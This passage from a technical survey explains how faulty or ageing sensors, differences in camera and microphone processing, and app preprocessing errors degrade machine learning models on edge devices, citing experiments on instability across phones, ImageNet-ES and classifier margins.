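| Missing data | no y(t) for some t | 20, 21, –, –, 24, 25 |
| Clock error | y(t) = x(t − k), with k = 1 | 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 |

Small offsets matter most where software adds readings up over time. A gyroscope measures the speed of rotation. If a stationary gyroscope has an offset of 0.01 radians per second, the software will calculate after a minute that it has turned by 34 degrees. An accelerometer offset of 0.1 m/s² makes the calculated position wrong by 5 metres after ten seconds and 180 metres after a minute. Both offsets are realistic. *NeuRIO* (2026), a system that tracks the positions of robots relative to one another, is trained on simulated motion sensors whose offsets have standard deviations of up to 0.015 radians per second and 0.15 m/s². The simulation also includes gain errors of up to about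 2% and axes misaligned by about a degree.

With sound, timing can matter more than volume. Sound takes about 0.3 milliseconds to travel the 10 centimetres between two microphones, so a clock error of 0.1 milliseconds between them noticeably shifts the direction a voice seems to come from. Clock errors can also grow over time. A clock that runs 0.005% fast gains about 4 seconds a day. Microphones also saturate when a sound is louder than the highest level they can record.

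Wearables often lose data altogether. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) lists loose sensors, empty batteries and failed wireless links among the causes. An empty battery removes every reading from one part of the body, while a broken gyroscope removes only the rotation data and leaves the accelerometer working.

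### Faults that look like valid data

The spike is the only reading in the table that is an impossible, or nearly impossible, room temperature, so a simple range check would catch it but miss every other fault. The drifting thermometer gives the same readings as a working thermometer in a room that warms in steps of 1.5 °C. The late clock is indistinguishable from an offset of −1 °C until the room stops warming. The only sign of a stuck sensor is that its readings don't vary, and some rooms really do stay at 22 °C.

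Missing data is easy to spot unless the software fills the gap. Many models first rescale each sensor's readings so that their average is zero. Fan and colleagues point out that if the software then writes a zero wherever a reading is missing, the model receives an ordinary value. A gap in a heart-rate signal, for example, becomes an average heart rate.

Calibrating a sensor means adjusting its readings to match those of a trusted instrument. Checking whether the calibration still holds normally requires that instrument again. Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* that the conventional method requires a reference sensor beside each device, which few homes or factories will have. According to *Agile Climate-Sensor Design and Calibration Algorithms Using Machine Learning* (2025), the alternative is to send the sensor back to a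 laboratory. This is expensive for a large network.

A second sensor inside the same device is only a limited check on the first, because the two can age together or at different rates. *Microwave Sensors for Dielectric Characterization* makes this point about sensors with a built-in reference channel, and adds that short laboratory tests rarely reveal ageing from moisture, corrosion or residue. Ageing is also slow enough to look like a seasonal change. *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability*, a study in New York, warns that a calibration based on about a month beside a reference instrument can fail in other seasons, even before the sensor has aged. Alarms for faulty sensors therefore have to rely on indirect signs.

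### Experiments with simulated faults

Researchers can measure the damage from a fault by adding it to good recordings and running the same model on both versions. Brandt and colleagues did this for "virtual sensors", models that estimate a quantity from other sensors' readings. They applied ten kinds of fault, each at twenty strengths, to one input channel at a time. One of these faults was a constant offset, which at full strength was three times the channel's standard deviation. Fan and colleagues removed data from recordings of people's everyday activities and scored models by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections and gives each activity equal weight.

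In the table, lower errors and higher F1 scores are better. The errors with faults are averages over all ten kinds of fault, all channels and all fault strengths.

| Task | Model | Simulated fault | Clean | With fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate from a wrist device | ModernTCN (neural network) | Average of ten kinds | Error of 2.4 beats/min | 5.3 |
| Same | XGBoost (decision trees) | Same | 9.5 | 12.4 |
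| Tyre temperature in a car | ModernTCN | Same | Error of 2.4 degrees | 11.4 |
| Same | XGBoost | Same | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Fine dust (PM2.5) in Beijing | ModernTCN | Same | Error of 60 µg/m³ | 69 |
| Same | XGBoost | Same | 61 | 66 |
| Activity, sensors all over the body | DeepConvLSTM (neural network) | 30% missing, as whole measurement axes | F1 of 83.6% | 76.6% |
| Same | HARMamba (neural network) | 30% missing, as whole sensor units | 91.0% | 86.3% |
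| Activity, one device in a pocket | HARMamba | Most damaging failure tested | 97.8% | 89.8% |

A model's accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to its accuracy when a sensor fails. ModernTCN was the most accurate model for tyre temperature on clean data and the least accurate with faults. For heart rate, its error more than doubled with faults but was still well below XGBoost's. The air-quality models lost little accuracy because they were not very accurate to begin with. For comparison, always guessing the average would give an error of about 113 µg/m³.

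The increase in error also depended on the type of fault. Averaged across all models and tasks, spikes raised the error by 19%, accelerating drift by 45% and a stuck value by 92%. These figures depend on the fault sizes that Brandt and colleagues chose. Their drift also develops within a single input window. A real sensor may take months to drift that far, so within one window it behaves more like a sensor with a constant offset.

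Fan and colleagues found that the pattern of missing data matters more than the amount. With 30% of the data missing, one neural network lost 1.6 points of F1 when the gaps were scattered single readings and 8.3 points when whole axes were missing. All the models were trained with simulated failures, so models trained only on complete recordings would probably have lost more. The study did not test drift or clock errors. In *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025), a system that combined several wearables lost less than 0.9 points when any one of them failed, because the others compensated for it.

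*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting models with clock errors, simulated by stretching or compressing part of the recorded time. The other faults included drift of up to 0.75 standard deviations, noise of up to 1 standard deviation, single spikes of up to 7.5 standard deviations, and gaps of up to half of the 96-hour history. Noise tended to harm forecasts of Beijing's air quality and a wind turbine's power the most, while frozen or missing readings were worse for road traffic and electrical transformers. On the traffic data, PatchTST had the lowest error without faults, but a larger error than ModernTCN when each model faced its worst fault. The readings were hourly, so the results provide little evidence about the millisecond timing errors that matter for sound or motion.

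### Sensors that aged in use

Gas sensors provide some of the clearest evidence of real ageing. Their response drifts gradually because of wear, contamination and changes in their surroundings. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) explains that even slight drift can distort the boundaries a model has learned between smells.

In *Temperature‐Modulated MEMS Gas Sensor Array Enabled by Physics‐Informed Deep Learning*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a chip with four metal-oxide sensors to detect the gases that a lithium-ion battery releases before it overheats. When the chip was new, their model identified the gas with an F1 score of 99.88%. After 30 days of continuous operation the score was 80.62%, and after 60 days performance had degraded noticeably. Simpler models did much worse after 30 days, with scores of 35.5% for a recurrent neural network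 and 25.6% for decision trees. The main model still detected whether any of the gases was present, with a score of 97.55% after 30 days, so a battery alarm might keep working for some time after the device began to confuse hydrogen with carbon monoxide. Luo and colleagues suggest that heat changed the structure of the sensing material and the resistance of the tiny heaters beneath it.

A model can depend less on absolute readings by using the differences between them. Subtracting an earlier reading from the current one cancels a sensor's constant offset. *LDAC-Net* (2026) builds such differences into a neural network and tests it on a 62-channel gas sensor array with twelve months of drift. The network reached 70.6% accuracy, compared with 43% to 59% for four standard models that used the raw signal.

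Electrochemical gas sensors, common in cheap air-quality monitors, slowly use up their electrolyte. Their nominal lifetime is about two years, according to the New York study. The study's nitrogen dioxide sensor also has a filter that removes ozone and would last roughly 400 days at the ozone levels measured there. As the filter wears out, the sensor responds increasingly to ozone as well as nitrogen dioxide. The resulting error rises and falls with the ozone level, so subtracting a constant cannot correct it.

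Particle sensors seem to degrade less with age, perhaps because they measure scattered light and consume no chemicals. *Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments* compared new sensors with ones that had spent 11.5 months outdoors. With the best correction formula, the typical error was 0.8 µg/m³ larger for the old sensors, and their corrected readings were now too low on average. The comparison used only five sensors over a short period. *Validation and Correction of PM2.5 Mass Concentrations*, a two-year comparison in Colorado, found little drift in consumer monitors.

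A sensor's signal can be too poor for any model to correct. *How Accurate Are Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors?*, a ten-month London study, used machine learning models to convert raw signals into pollution levels at two sites. It scored them by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The scores at the two sites were 0.74 and 0.58 for the particle sensor, and 0.23 and 0.37 for the nitrogen dioxide sensor. The ozone sensor failed completely.

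### Faulty sensor data in training

A sensor fault during inference affects only the device that has it, and ends when someone repairs or replaces the sensor. Faulty readings in the training data cause the same errors on every device that runs the model, even those with working sensors, until the developers retrain it.

Belgoumri and colleagues describe training as a search for the model f with the smallest average loss over n collected examples:

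R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

Xᵢ stands for the readings in example i, Yᵢ for the recorded answer, and ℓ for the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from that answer. The formula treats a faulty reading like any other. With more examples, the average loss gets closer to the expected loss on data from the same source. If that source includes a constant sensor error, more data only makes the model fit the error more precisely.

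Suppose that vaccines spoil above 8 °C and that a model learns when to raise an alarm from past temperature readings and spoilage records. If the training sensors read 3 °C too high, the model learns to raise the alarm at a reading of 11 °C. In a refrigerator with an accurate sensor, the alarm then goes off at 11 °C, which is too late to prevent spoilage. If the training data were accurate and only the refrigerator's sensor reads 3 °C too high, the alarm goes off at a true 5 °C, which wastes time, but no vaccine spoils. If both the training sensors and the refrigerator's sensor read 3 °C too high, the alarm correctly goes off at a true 8 °C. The harm comes from the mismatch between training and use, so replacing an old sensor with a more accurate one can make predictions worse.

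Random noise in the training data largely cancels out over many examples if it affects only the recorded answers and averages zero. Noise in the inputs, however, weakens the relation that the model learns. In a straight-line fit with one input, noise with the same variance as the true signal halves the slope. Toussaint and Ding (2020) write in *Machine Learning Systems in the IoT* that errors made while processing the data can spread through all the later steps, and they compare these errors to bugs in code.

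Drift in the training data can also mislead a model when it correlates with the correct answer. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) describes gas recordings made over 16 months, in which the experimenters presented each gas in batches. The sensors' readings before any gas arrived had shifted between sessions and often indicated which gas came next. A model can do well on such data by recognising the session instead of the gas, but it will then fail on data recorded on a new day.

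Models are usually tested on a random split of the data, which hides the effect of sensor drift. In *Breath-Dx*, Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) collected breath samples from 1,234 people over 13 weeks with a 17-channel electronic nose and trained ten kinds of model to recognise diseases. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random person without it (0.5 is chance). Scores were 0.05 to 0.12 lower when training and test samples came from different weeks than when all the weeks were mixed at random. With the weeks kept separate, the best scores for some lung diseases were 0.74 to 0.76. Poddiakov and colleagues attribute the drop to drift, but the mix of patients also changed from week to week, and all the tuberculosis patients came from a second clinic in the last two weeks.

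Faulty training data is harder to find when it never leaves the devices. In federated learning, each phone or sensor trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a server, which averages them. Belgoumri and colleagues contrast this with ordinary distributed training, where the whole dataset is visible within the network and faults are at least easy to detect. If one of a hundred equally weighted devices has a bad sensor, its parameters make up 1% of the average. But averaging does not remove the error if all hundred have the same type of sensor and it drifts in the same direction.

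## Differences in how devices capture and process data

Even phones that are working properly record the same scene as different pixel values. Before a model receives a picture, the device exposes the sensor, processes its readings, compresses and decompresses the result, and fits it to the model's input size. The settings for these steps differ between manufacturers, phone models, software versions and apps. A model trained on pictures produced with one set of settings can lose accuracy on pictures produced with another because of this difference in inputs, a form of covariate shift.

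### From the raw reading to the model's input

A camera first controls how much light the sensor collects and how strongly it amplifies the signal. The shutter speed t is the time for which the sensor collects light. The aperture is the opening in the lens. Photographers describe it by the f-number F, the lens's focal length divided by the diameter of the opening, so a larger f-number means a smaller opening. ISO is the amplification. Until a pixel saturates, its brightness is proportional to

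L · t · ISO / F²

where L is the brightness of the scene.

Camera settings that give equally bright pictures can produce different amounts of noise and blur. An exposure of 1/50 second at ISO 200 is as bright as one of 1/800 second at ISO 3,200, but the shorter exposure collects a sixteenth as many photons, so its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as high where photon noise dominates. However, an object that crosses the picture at 1,000 pixels a second smears over 20 pixels in the longer exposure, compared with just over 1 in the shorter one. A wider aperture lets in more light but blurs objects nearer or farther than the point of focus.

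The image signal processor (ISP) then turns the raw measurements into a finished picture. It fills in each pixel's missing colours, balances the colours so that white paper looks white under a yellow lamp, suppresses noise, sharpens edges and applies a tone curve that brightens the darker areas. If a pixel's reading is 20% of the maximum, a tone curve that raises this fraction to the power 1/2.2 gives 123 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, while one with the power 1/1.8 gives 104. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), a study of phones that measure how cloudy water is, lists most of these steps among the reasons a model tested on one phone may not work on another. It also lists software updates, so even a single phone can change.

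Next, the device usually compresses the picture. JPEG, the most common format, divides it into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. The software divides the strength of each pattern by a step size, which is larger at lower quality settings, and rounds the result. With a step of 10, a strength of 37 becomes 4, which decodes to 40. With a step of 25, it becomes 1, which decodes to 25, and a strength of 12 becomes 0. PNG files, by contrast, preserve every pixel value.

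Many networks accept images of only 224 × 224 pixels, so software has to shrink a photo that may be thousands of pixels wide. Some methods copy the nearest original pixel, and others average all the pixels in an area. Shrinking the row 255, 0, 0, 0, 255, 0, 0, 0 to a quarter of its length by copying the first pixel of every four gives 255, 255, which is white. Averaging every four pixels gives 64, 64, which is dark grey.

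Finally, software converts the pixel values from 0–255 to the range used in training, which is −1 to 1 for some networks and 0 to 1 for others. If an app supplies values from 0 to 1 to a network trained on −1 to 1, a pixel of original value v has the same effect as a correctly scaled pixel of value v/2 + 127.5. White stays white, but black becomes mid-grey, and the picture loses half its contrast. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a washed-out image that the model still partly recognises, which makes the bug hard to notice.

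None of these mismatches triggers an error message. The input is still a grid of numbers of the right size and type, so the model runs normally and returns an answer.

### Instability

A model can be equally accurate on two phones and still give different answers on them. To measure this, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, introduced instability, the share of scenes that a model gets right in at least one environment and wrong in another:

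instability = (1/|X|) Σ 1[ŷᵢ(x) = y(x) and ŷⱼ(x) ≠ y(x) for some i and j in P]

The sum runs over every scene x in the set X, and |X| is the number of scenes. P is the set of environments, such as phones or file formats. The correct answer is y(x), and ŷᵢ(x) is the model's answer in environment i. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two phones photograph the same ten objects:

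| Photo | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Phone B | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Each phone is right on six of the ten photos, so both are 60% accurate. Only one phone is right on each of photos 6 and 7, so the instability is 20%. Both phones are wrong on photos 8 to 10, so those photos do not count towards instability, even if the wrong answers differ. Adding a third phone could raise the instability but never lower it, so figures for different numbers of environments are not directly comparable.

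### One model on five phones

Cidon and colleagues collected 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. They showed the pictures on a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains and photographed the screen with five phones on a fixed mount: a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, and models from LG, HTC and Motorola. Apps synchronised the phones with the screen. A single copy of MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, classified the resulting 68,125 photos. The researchers checked the answers by hand and accepted reasonable alternatives, such as "red wine" for a wine bottle.

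The model's accuracy ranged from 59% to 64% depending on the phone, but for 14–17% of the images it was right on at least one phone and wrong on another. Repeated photos from the same phone also produced disagreement, though much less. A Galaxy S10 took two photos of a water bottle a second apart without anyone touching it, and the model labelled one of them "bubble". Some of the instability therefore comes from the random noise in any photograph.

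To separate the causes, Cidon and colleagues varied one step at a time:

| Step | Environments compared | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 100, 85 and 50 | 54.0%, 54.3%, 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF | 53.9%, 53.9%, 55.2%, 54.4% | 9.66% |
| Image signal processing | ImageMagick, Adobe Photoshop | 54.75%, 49.96% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system | Five phones with the same image files | Not compared | 0.64% |

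The first three tests used raw photos from the iPhone and the Samsung. Lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 50 shrank the average file from 3.05 to 0.25 megabytes and slightly raised accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen no problem. Accuracy changed more between images processed with ImageMagick and those processed with Photoshop. If both accuracy figures refer to the same photos, the model classified about 9.5% of them correctly only in the ImageMagick version and about 4.7% only in the Photoshop version.

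The image processing figure is an estimate of what different ISPs might do. The researchers could not access the full ISP on any phone, so they used two desktop programs as stand-ins. The figures in the table do not add up to a total, because the same difficult photo can be unstable in several tests.

Cidon and colleagues also retrained the model to respond in the same way to two versions of a picture. They paired each training photo x with an altered version x′ and minimised

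L = L₀(x) + α · Lₛ(x, x′)

L₀ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, Lₛ grows with the difference between the network's responses to x and x′, and α sets the weight of Lₛ. With Samsung photos as x and iPhone photos of the same images as x′, instability between the two phones fell to 3.91%. With only ten iPhone photos for each type of object, instability was 4.22%. Artificial changes to colour, brightness and JPEG quality, which require no photos from a second phone, reduced it to 4.52% at best.

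The reported reduction of up to about 75% is consistent with a comparison against the original instability of 14–17%. Much of that reduction came from ordinary retraining on Samsung photos, which lowered instability to 7.22% without the second penalty. The best version of the method reduced instability by 46% relative to that figure. The test covered only two phones and five types of object, so it provides little evidence about other phones or objects.

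Bypassing the phones' own processing helped less. When Cidon and colleagues converted raw files from both phones with the same software, instability fell by only 11.5% on average. One reason may be that a phone's image signal processor has often already partly processed its "raw" files.

### The same input on different processors

In the processor test, five other phones ran the model on identical image files. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones produced matching results, which differed slightly from those of the Samsung, Google and Sony phones. Cidon and colleagues traced the difference to how the phones decoded JPEG files. The difference disappeared when they repeated the test with PNG files.

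Different processors can still produce different answers from identical inputs. A computer rounds the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains that the software that runs models selects different routines on different chips, and these routines can add numbers in different orders. The order doesn't affect sums of integers as long as the total is small enough for the integer format, which is one advantage of storing a model's numbers as 8-bit integers.

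The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a decision. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) compared language models on a Mac and a small edge board, using multiple-choice questions about drones. The two computers had similar accuracy but chose different answers to some questions. All 20 disagreements recurred in every repetition, even when both computers received identical input. The study did not identify the calculation responsible, but it shows that a test on a developer's computer cannot guarantee the same decisions on the device.

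Bugs in these routines can reduce accuracy far more than rounding does. Qiu and colleagues found that some versions of MobileNet stored as 8-bit integers had 0% accuracy on a phone because the code for particular operations was faulty. The models still ran, but some returned the same output for every picture.

### Exposure and the ImageNet-ES dataset

Cidon and colleagues kept the lighting constant and did not study exposure. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) varied both in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, with ImageNet-ES, a dataset of 202,000 real captures. They selected 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet categories, displayed each on a large screen in a dark room, and photographed it with a Canon camera. Two ceiling lamps were either on or off. For the 1,000 pictures in the test set, the camera took five shots with auto exposure and one with each of 27 manual settings,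 which combined three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures.

The table shows the accuracy of several models on the original pictures and on the photographs of the screen.

| Model | Originals | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 with more training data and heavy augmentation | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
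| EfficientNet-B0 (5 million parameters) | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h (632 million) | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g (1.1 billion) | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Under auto exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 percentage points of accuracy and DINOv2-g lost about 10. Larger models trained on more data were much more tolerant, but the camera settings mattered as much as the model. With the best setting, EfficientNet-B0 came within a percentage point of DINOv2-g under auto exposure, although DINOv2-g has about 220 times as many parameters. Baek and colleagues suggest that auto exposure does badly because engineers design it to produce pictures that look good to people. Some of the pictures the models classified best were hard for people to make out.

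For an ordinary device, the auto exposure column is the most relevant. The last column is an upper limit for a fixed setting, because Baek and colleagues picked the best settings by their accuracy on the test photos, and a camera in the field does not have the correct answers needed to do this. The average of the 27 settings is not typical of real use either. The settings range from 1/1000 second at f/16 and ISO 250 to 1/4 second at f/5 and ISO 16,000. By the exposure formula, the second is about 160,000 times as bright as the first, so many of the photos were bound to be almost black or white.

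Augmentation, or training on artificially altered pictures, gave mixed results. Baek and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on a small set of pictures with simple colour changes, and it scored 51.7% on the simulated corruptions of ImageNet-C and 50.4% on the real photos of ImageNet-ES. Adding two heavier methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, raised the ImageNet-C score to 57.4% but lowered the ImageNet-ES score to 49.1%. The model did better on the ImageNet-ES test photos, scoring 55.8%, when half of its training pictures were replaced with photos from a separate part of ImageNet-ES and no colour changes were used.

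The 1.3-point drop is small and comes from brief retraining on pictures of about 1,000 scenes. Another ResNet-50 in the table, trained with heavy augmentation and more data throughout, beat the standard version by 21 points under auto exposure. Heavy augmentation may therefore help with real exposure changes in some circumstances, but a better score on simulated corruptions does not prove that it will.

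ViM and ASH, two newer methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, were worse than the older MSP and ODIN at identifying photos that the model would misclassify, but ViM was better at spotting unfamiliar types of object.

### Printed pictures and more lighting conditions

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet-ES is also limited because the camera photographed a screen. A screen emits its own light, so the ceiling lamps affect it less than they would affect a real bottle or backpack. A screen also doesn't show how light and shadow fall on a solid object.

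In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) built a second dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, using printed pictures instead of a screen. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them under six lighting conditions, with lamps of varying brightness on the left and right. The camera again took five shots with auto exposure and 27 with manual settings of each picture under each condition, which produced 192,000 photos.

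Accuracy fell much further with the prints than with the screen. Under auto exposure, ResNet-50 scored 17.6% and DINOv2-g 62.8%. Twelve models averaged 34.2%, compared with 59.8% on ImageNet-ES. DINOv2-g correctly classified 92.8% of the prints in at least one of the photos taken with manual settings, so the prints themselves did not cause most of this loss.

The new dataset also changes the conclusion about auto exposure. On average, the twelve models did worse under auto exposure than under a random manual setting with the screen (59.8% against 65.6%), but better with the prints (34.2% against 21.4%). Auto exposure is therefore not generally worse than a random manual setting, though it is still far from the best setting.

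No single setting worked well everywhere. The one with the best average across all twelve models and both datasets gave ResNet-50 an accuracy of 49.5% on the screen and 38.2% on the prints. Choosing the best setting for each picture with hindsight would have raised these to 92.4% and 63.1%. The screen figure is higher than ResNet-50's accuracy on the original pictures. Both hindsight figures are somewhat inflated, because 27 attempts at each picture give a model 27 chances of a lucky guess. Even so, the large gap suggests that a device could gain from choosing its camera settings to suit the model and the scene.

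*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses in CLIP, a vision-language model that matches pictures with text. CLIP scored 87.6% on the original pictures, 49.0% on ImageNet-ES under auto exposure and 37.7% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. The paper also tested seven methods that adapt to each picture during use. Adding simulated changes in brightness and colour to these methods lowered the accuracy of all seven on ImageNet-ES and made little difference on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. Such changes cannot recover detail that the camera has lost to saturation or noise.

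Both datasets come from one camera and flat, motionless pictures, so they do not show how often a phone in ordinary use will fail. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve deepfake detectors, which try to recognise computer-generated pictures, on a million real smartphone photos. For ten of them, the false alarm rate varied by less than 8 percentage points across light levels. For the other two, it rose by 12.0 and 24.6 points in very low light. Only about 0.03% of the photos came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the study provides little evidence about the heavier, AI-based processing in current phones.

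### Preprocessing errors in apps

Training software often resizes, crops and scales pictures automatically. An app developer has to reproduce these steps exactly, usually in different software and without complete instructions. Qiu and colleagues asked engineers who ship such apps about common mistakes, then introduced the mistakes one at a time into an image classification app on Android phones. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy across several networks.

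| Mistake | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1–3% |
| Red and blue swapped | 7–19% |
| Wrong range of values | Up to 20% |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

Rotation reduced performance the most, even though many of the networks had seen rotated or flipped pictures in training. A phone can easily cause this error when its owner turns it sideways and the app ignores the change. Object detectors were less sensitive. Swapped colours or a wrong range of pixel values lowered their mean average precision by up to 4%, and a different resizing method lowered it by only 0.1%. Speech models take sound as a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and they also performed much worse when that picture was scaled wrongly. Qiu and colleagues report that companies can need weeks or even months to find such faults.

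Many networks learn from pictures cropped to the center, and *MLModelScope* (2020) found that skipping this crop changed accuracy by 1.45–7.5%.

An app can also cause a mismatch without containing an obvious mistake. *SysNoise* (2023) tested more than 20 image classifiers after changing the software that decoded, resized or otherwise handled their inputs. One ResNet-50 was 76.6% accurate with the resizing method used in its training, the "bilinear" method from the software library Pillow. Its accuracy fell to 75.3% with the "bilinear" method from another library, OpenCV, and to 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-pixel method. Training on a random mixture of six resizing methods kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4%, whichever of the six the researchers used in testing.

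Accuracy fell most in the smallest networks. MCUNet, built for a chip with 320 kilobytes of memory, was 63.4% accurate and lost up to 9.3 points when only the resizing method changed. The much larger ViT-Base lost at most 0.7 points. Edge devices often need small networks, so they are more exposed to this problem than servers.

Small mismatches can add up. When *SysNoise* combined several, including differences in how hardware carries out the network's operations, ResNet-50 lost 4.0 points, and an object detector based on it lost 10.7 of its 37.4 points of mean average precision.

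### Microphones and motion sensors

Microphones differ in how strongly they respond to each frequency, and the devices around them differ in how they filter noise and combine signals. In *Mic2Mic*, Mathur, Isopoussu and colleagues (2020) re-recorded 5.4 hours of English speech from 40 people on three microphones at once, with no background noise, and ran the recordings through DeepSpeech2, a speech recognition model. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken, was 23.49% with the ReSpeaker microphone, 26.10% with a cheap USB microphone and 41.13% with the Matrix Voice.

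The error rate on the original recordings was 6.5%. Replaying the speech may account for some of the increase, so the differences between the microphones are better evidence of the devices' effect. All three recorded the same sound at the same time, but the worst gave about 1.75 times as many errors as the best. Matrix Voice recorded little power at high frequencies, which help to distinguish consonants such as "s" and "f". Mathur and colleagues could not tell whether the microphone itself or its built-in processing was responsible.

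Motion sensors vary too. *Enhancing Causal Estimation through Unlabeled Offline Data* (2022) draws on a 2015 study by Stisen and colleagues in which nine people carried different smartphones while doing a set of activities. The phones' accelerometers differed in precision, gain, offset and sampling rate, and some did not sample at a steady rate. *A Case-Study on Variations Observed in Accelerometers Across Devices* (2022) found differences even between devices that should have been identical, though it tested only a few. The operating system set the sampling rate on the Android phones it tested, so the sensor manufacturer's specifications were not a reliable guide to the actual rate.

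A sampling rate that differs from the one used in training can cause a model to make errors even when every reading is accurate. Suppose a model learned to recognise activities from blocks of 100 readings taken at 50 per second, so each block covers two seconds. Someone walking at two steps a second takes four steps in that time. On a phone that takes 100 readings a second, the same block covers only one second and contains two steps, as a training block would for someone walking at half the speed.

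## How a changed input becomes a wrong prediction

Fog, an ageing sensor and an unfamiliar phone all change the numbers the model receives. Whether this changes the model's answer depends on how close the original input was to the boundary between two answers, and on how heavily the model weighs the numbers that changed.

### A linear classifier and its margin

A linear classifier is the simplest model that shows this. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. For a choice between the signs "30" and "80", let

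s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

be the score for "30" minus the score for "80". The d inputs x₁ to x_d could be pixel values, w₁ to w_d are their weights, and b is a constant. The classifier answers "30" if s is positive and "80" if it is negative. The margin m is the gap between the score for the chosen class and the score for the runner-up, which here is the size of s.

Suppose the answer is right, and noise then adds an independent random amount to each input, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The variances add up, so the score changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + w_d²). If the noise is normally distributed, the answer flips with probability

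P(flip) = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With m = 1 and ‖w‖ = 2, noise of σ = 0.125 flips the answer 0.003% of the time, noise of σ = 0.25 flips it 2.3%, and noise of σ = 0.5 flips it 15.9%. A device can therefore seem unaffected by growing noise until errors suddenly become frequent. The margin matters as much as the noise. If m were 0.2, noise of σ = 0.25 would flip the answer 34% of the time.

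### Random, systematic and adversarial changes

Changes of equal size can have very different effects on the score. Suppose the inputs are the 10,000 red values of a small picture, and 5,200 of the weights are +0.02 and the other 4,800 are −0.02, so that ‖w‖ is again 2. The table shows how the score changes when every input changes by 0.25.

| Change | Calculation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
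| Random: each input goes up or down by chance | √10,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 | About 0.5, in either direction |
| Systematic: a red cast raises every input | (5,200 − 4,800) × 0.02 × 0.25 | 2 |
| Adversarial: each input moves in the most harmful direction | 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 | 50 |

Random changes to the inputs mostly cancel out, but changes that all push the score in the same direction add up. With d equally weighted inputs, these aligned changes move the score √d times as far as random changes of the same size. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388.

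The red cast moves the score four times as far as the random noise, although only slightly more than half of the weights are positive. It moves the score in the same direction for every picture, so the model misreads many "80" signs as "30" and becomes more certain of the real "30" signs. If exactly half of the weights were positive, the cast would not move the score, so the harm from a systematic change depends on the model as well as on the size of the change.

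Neural networks aren't linear, but the same ratio holds for them if the boundary between two answers is fairly flat. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this and also covers cases between random noise and a full attack, in which a change can combine only k randomly chosen directions. The smallest such change that alters the answer is about √(d/k) times as large as the smallest unrestricted one, which is only ten times as large if k is 1% of d. In tests on four combinations of image classifier and dataset, the average result was within 10% of the prediction. In one demonstration, copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", too faint to see, made a network label a picture as a pineapple.

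A colour cast or a new tone curve also changes a picture along only a few directions. Nobody chooses those directions to cause errors, so the effect can fall anywhere between that of random noise and that of an adversarial change. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended the analysis to noise that affects only some inputs, rounding errors, and noise that is correlated between inputs.

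### Where natural errors and attacks part ways

The margin formula also works backwards. If noise of size σ causes errors at a rate of μ, the distance from the original input to the nearest error in a linear model is

distance = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

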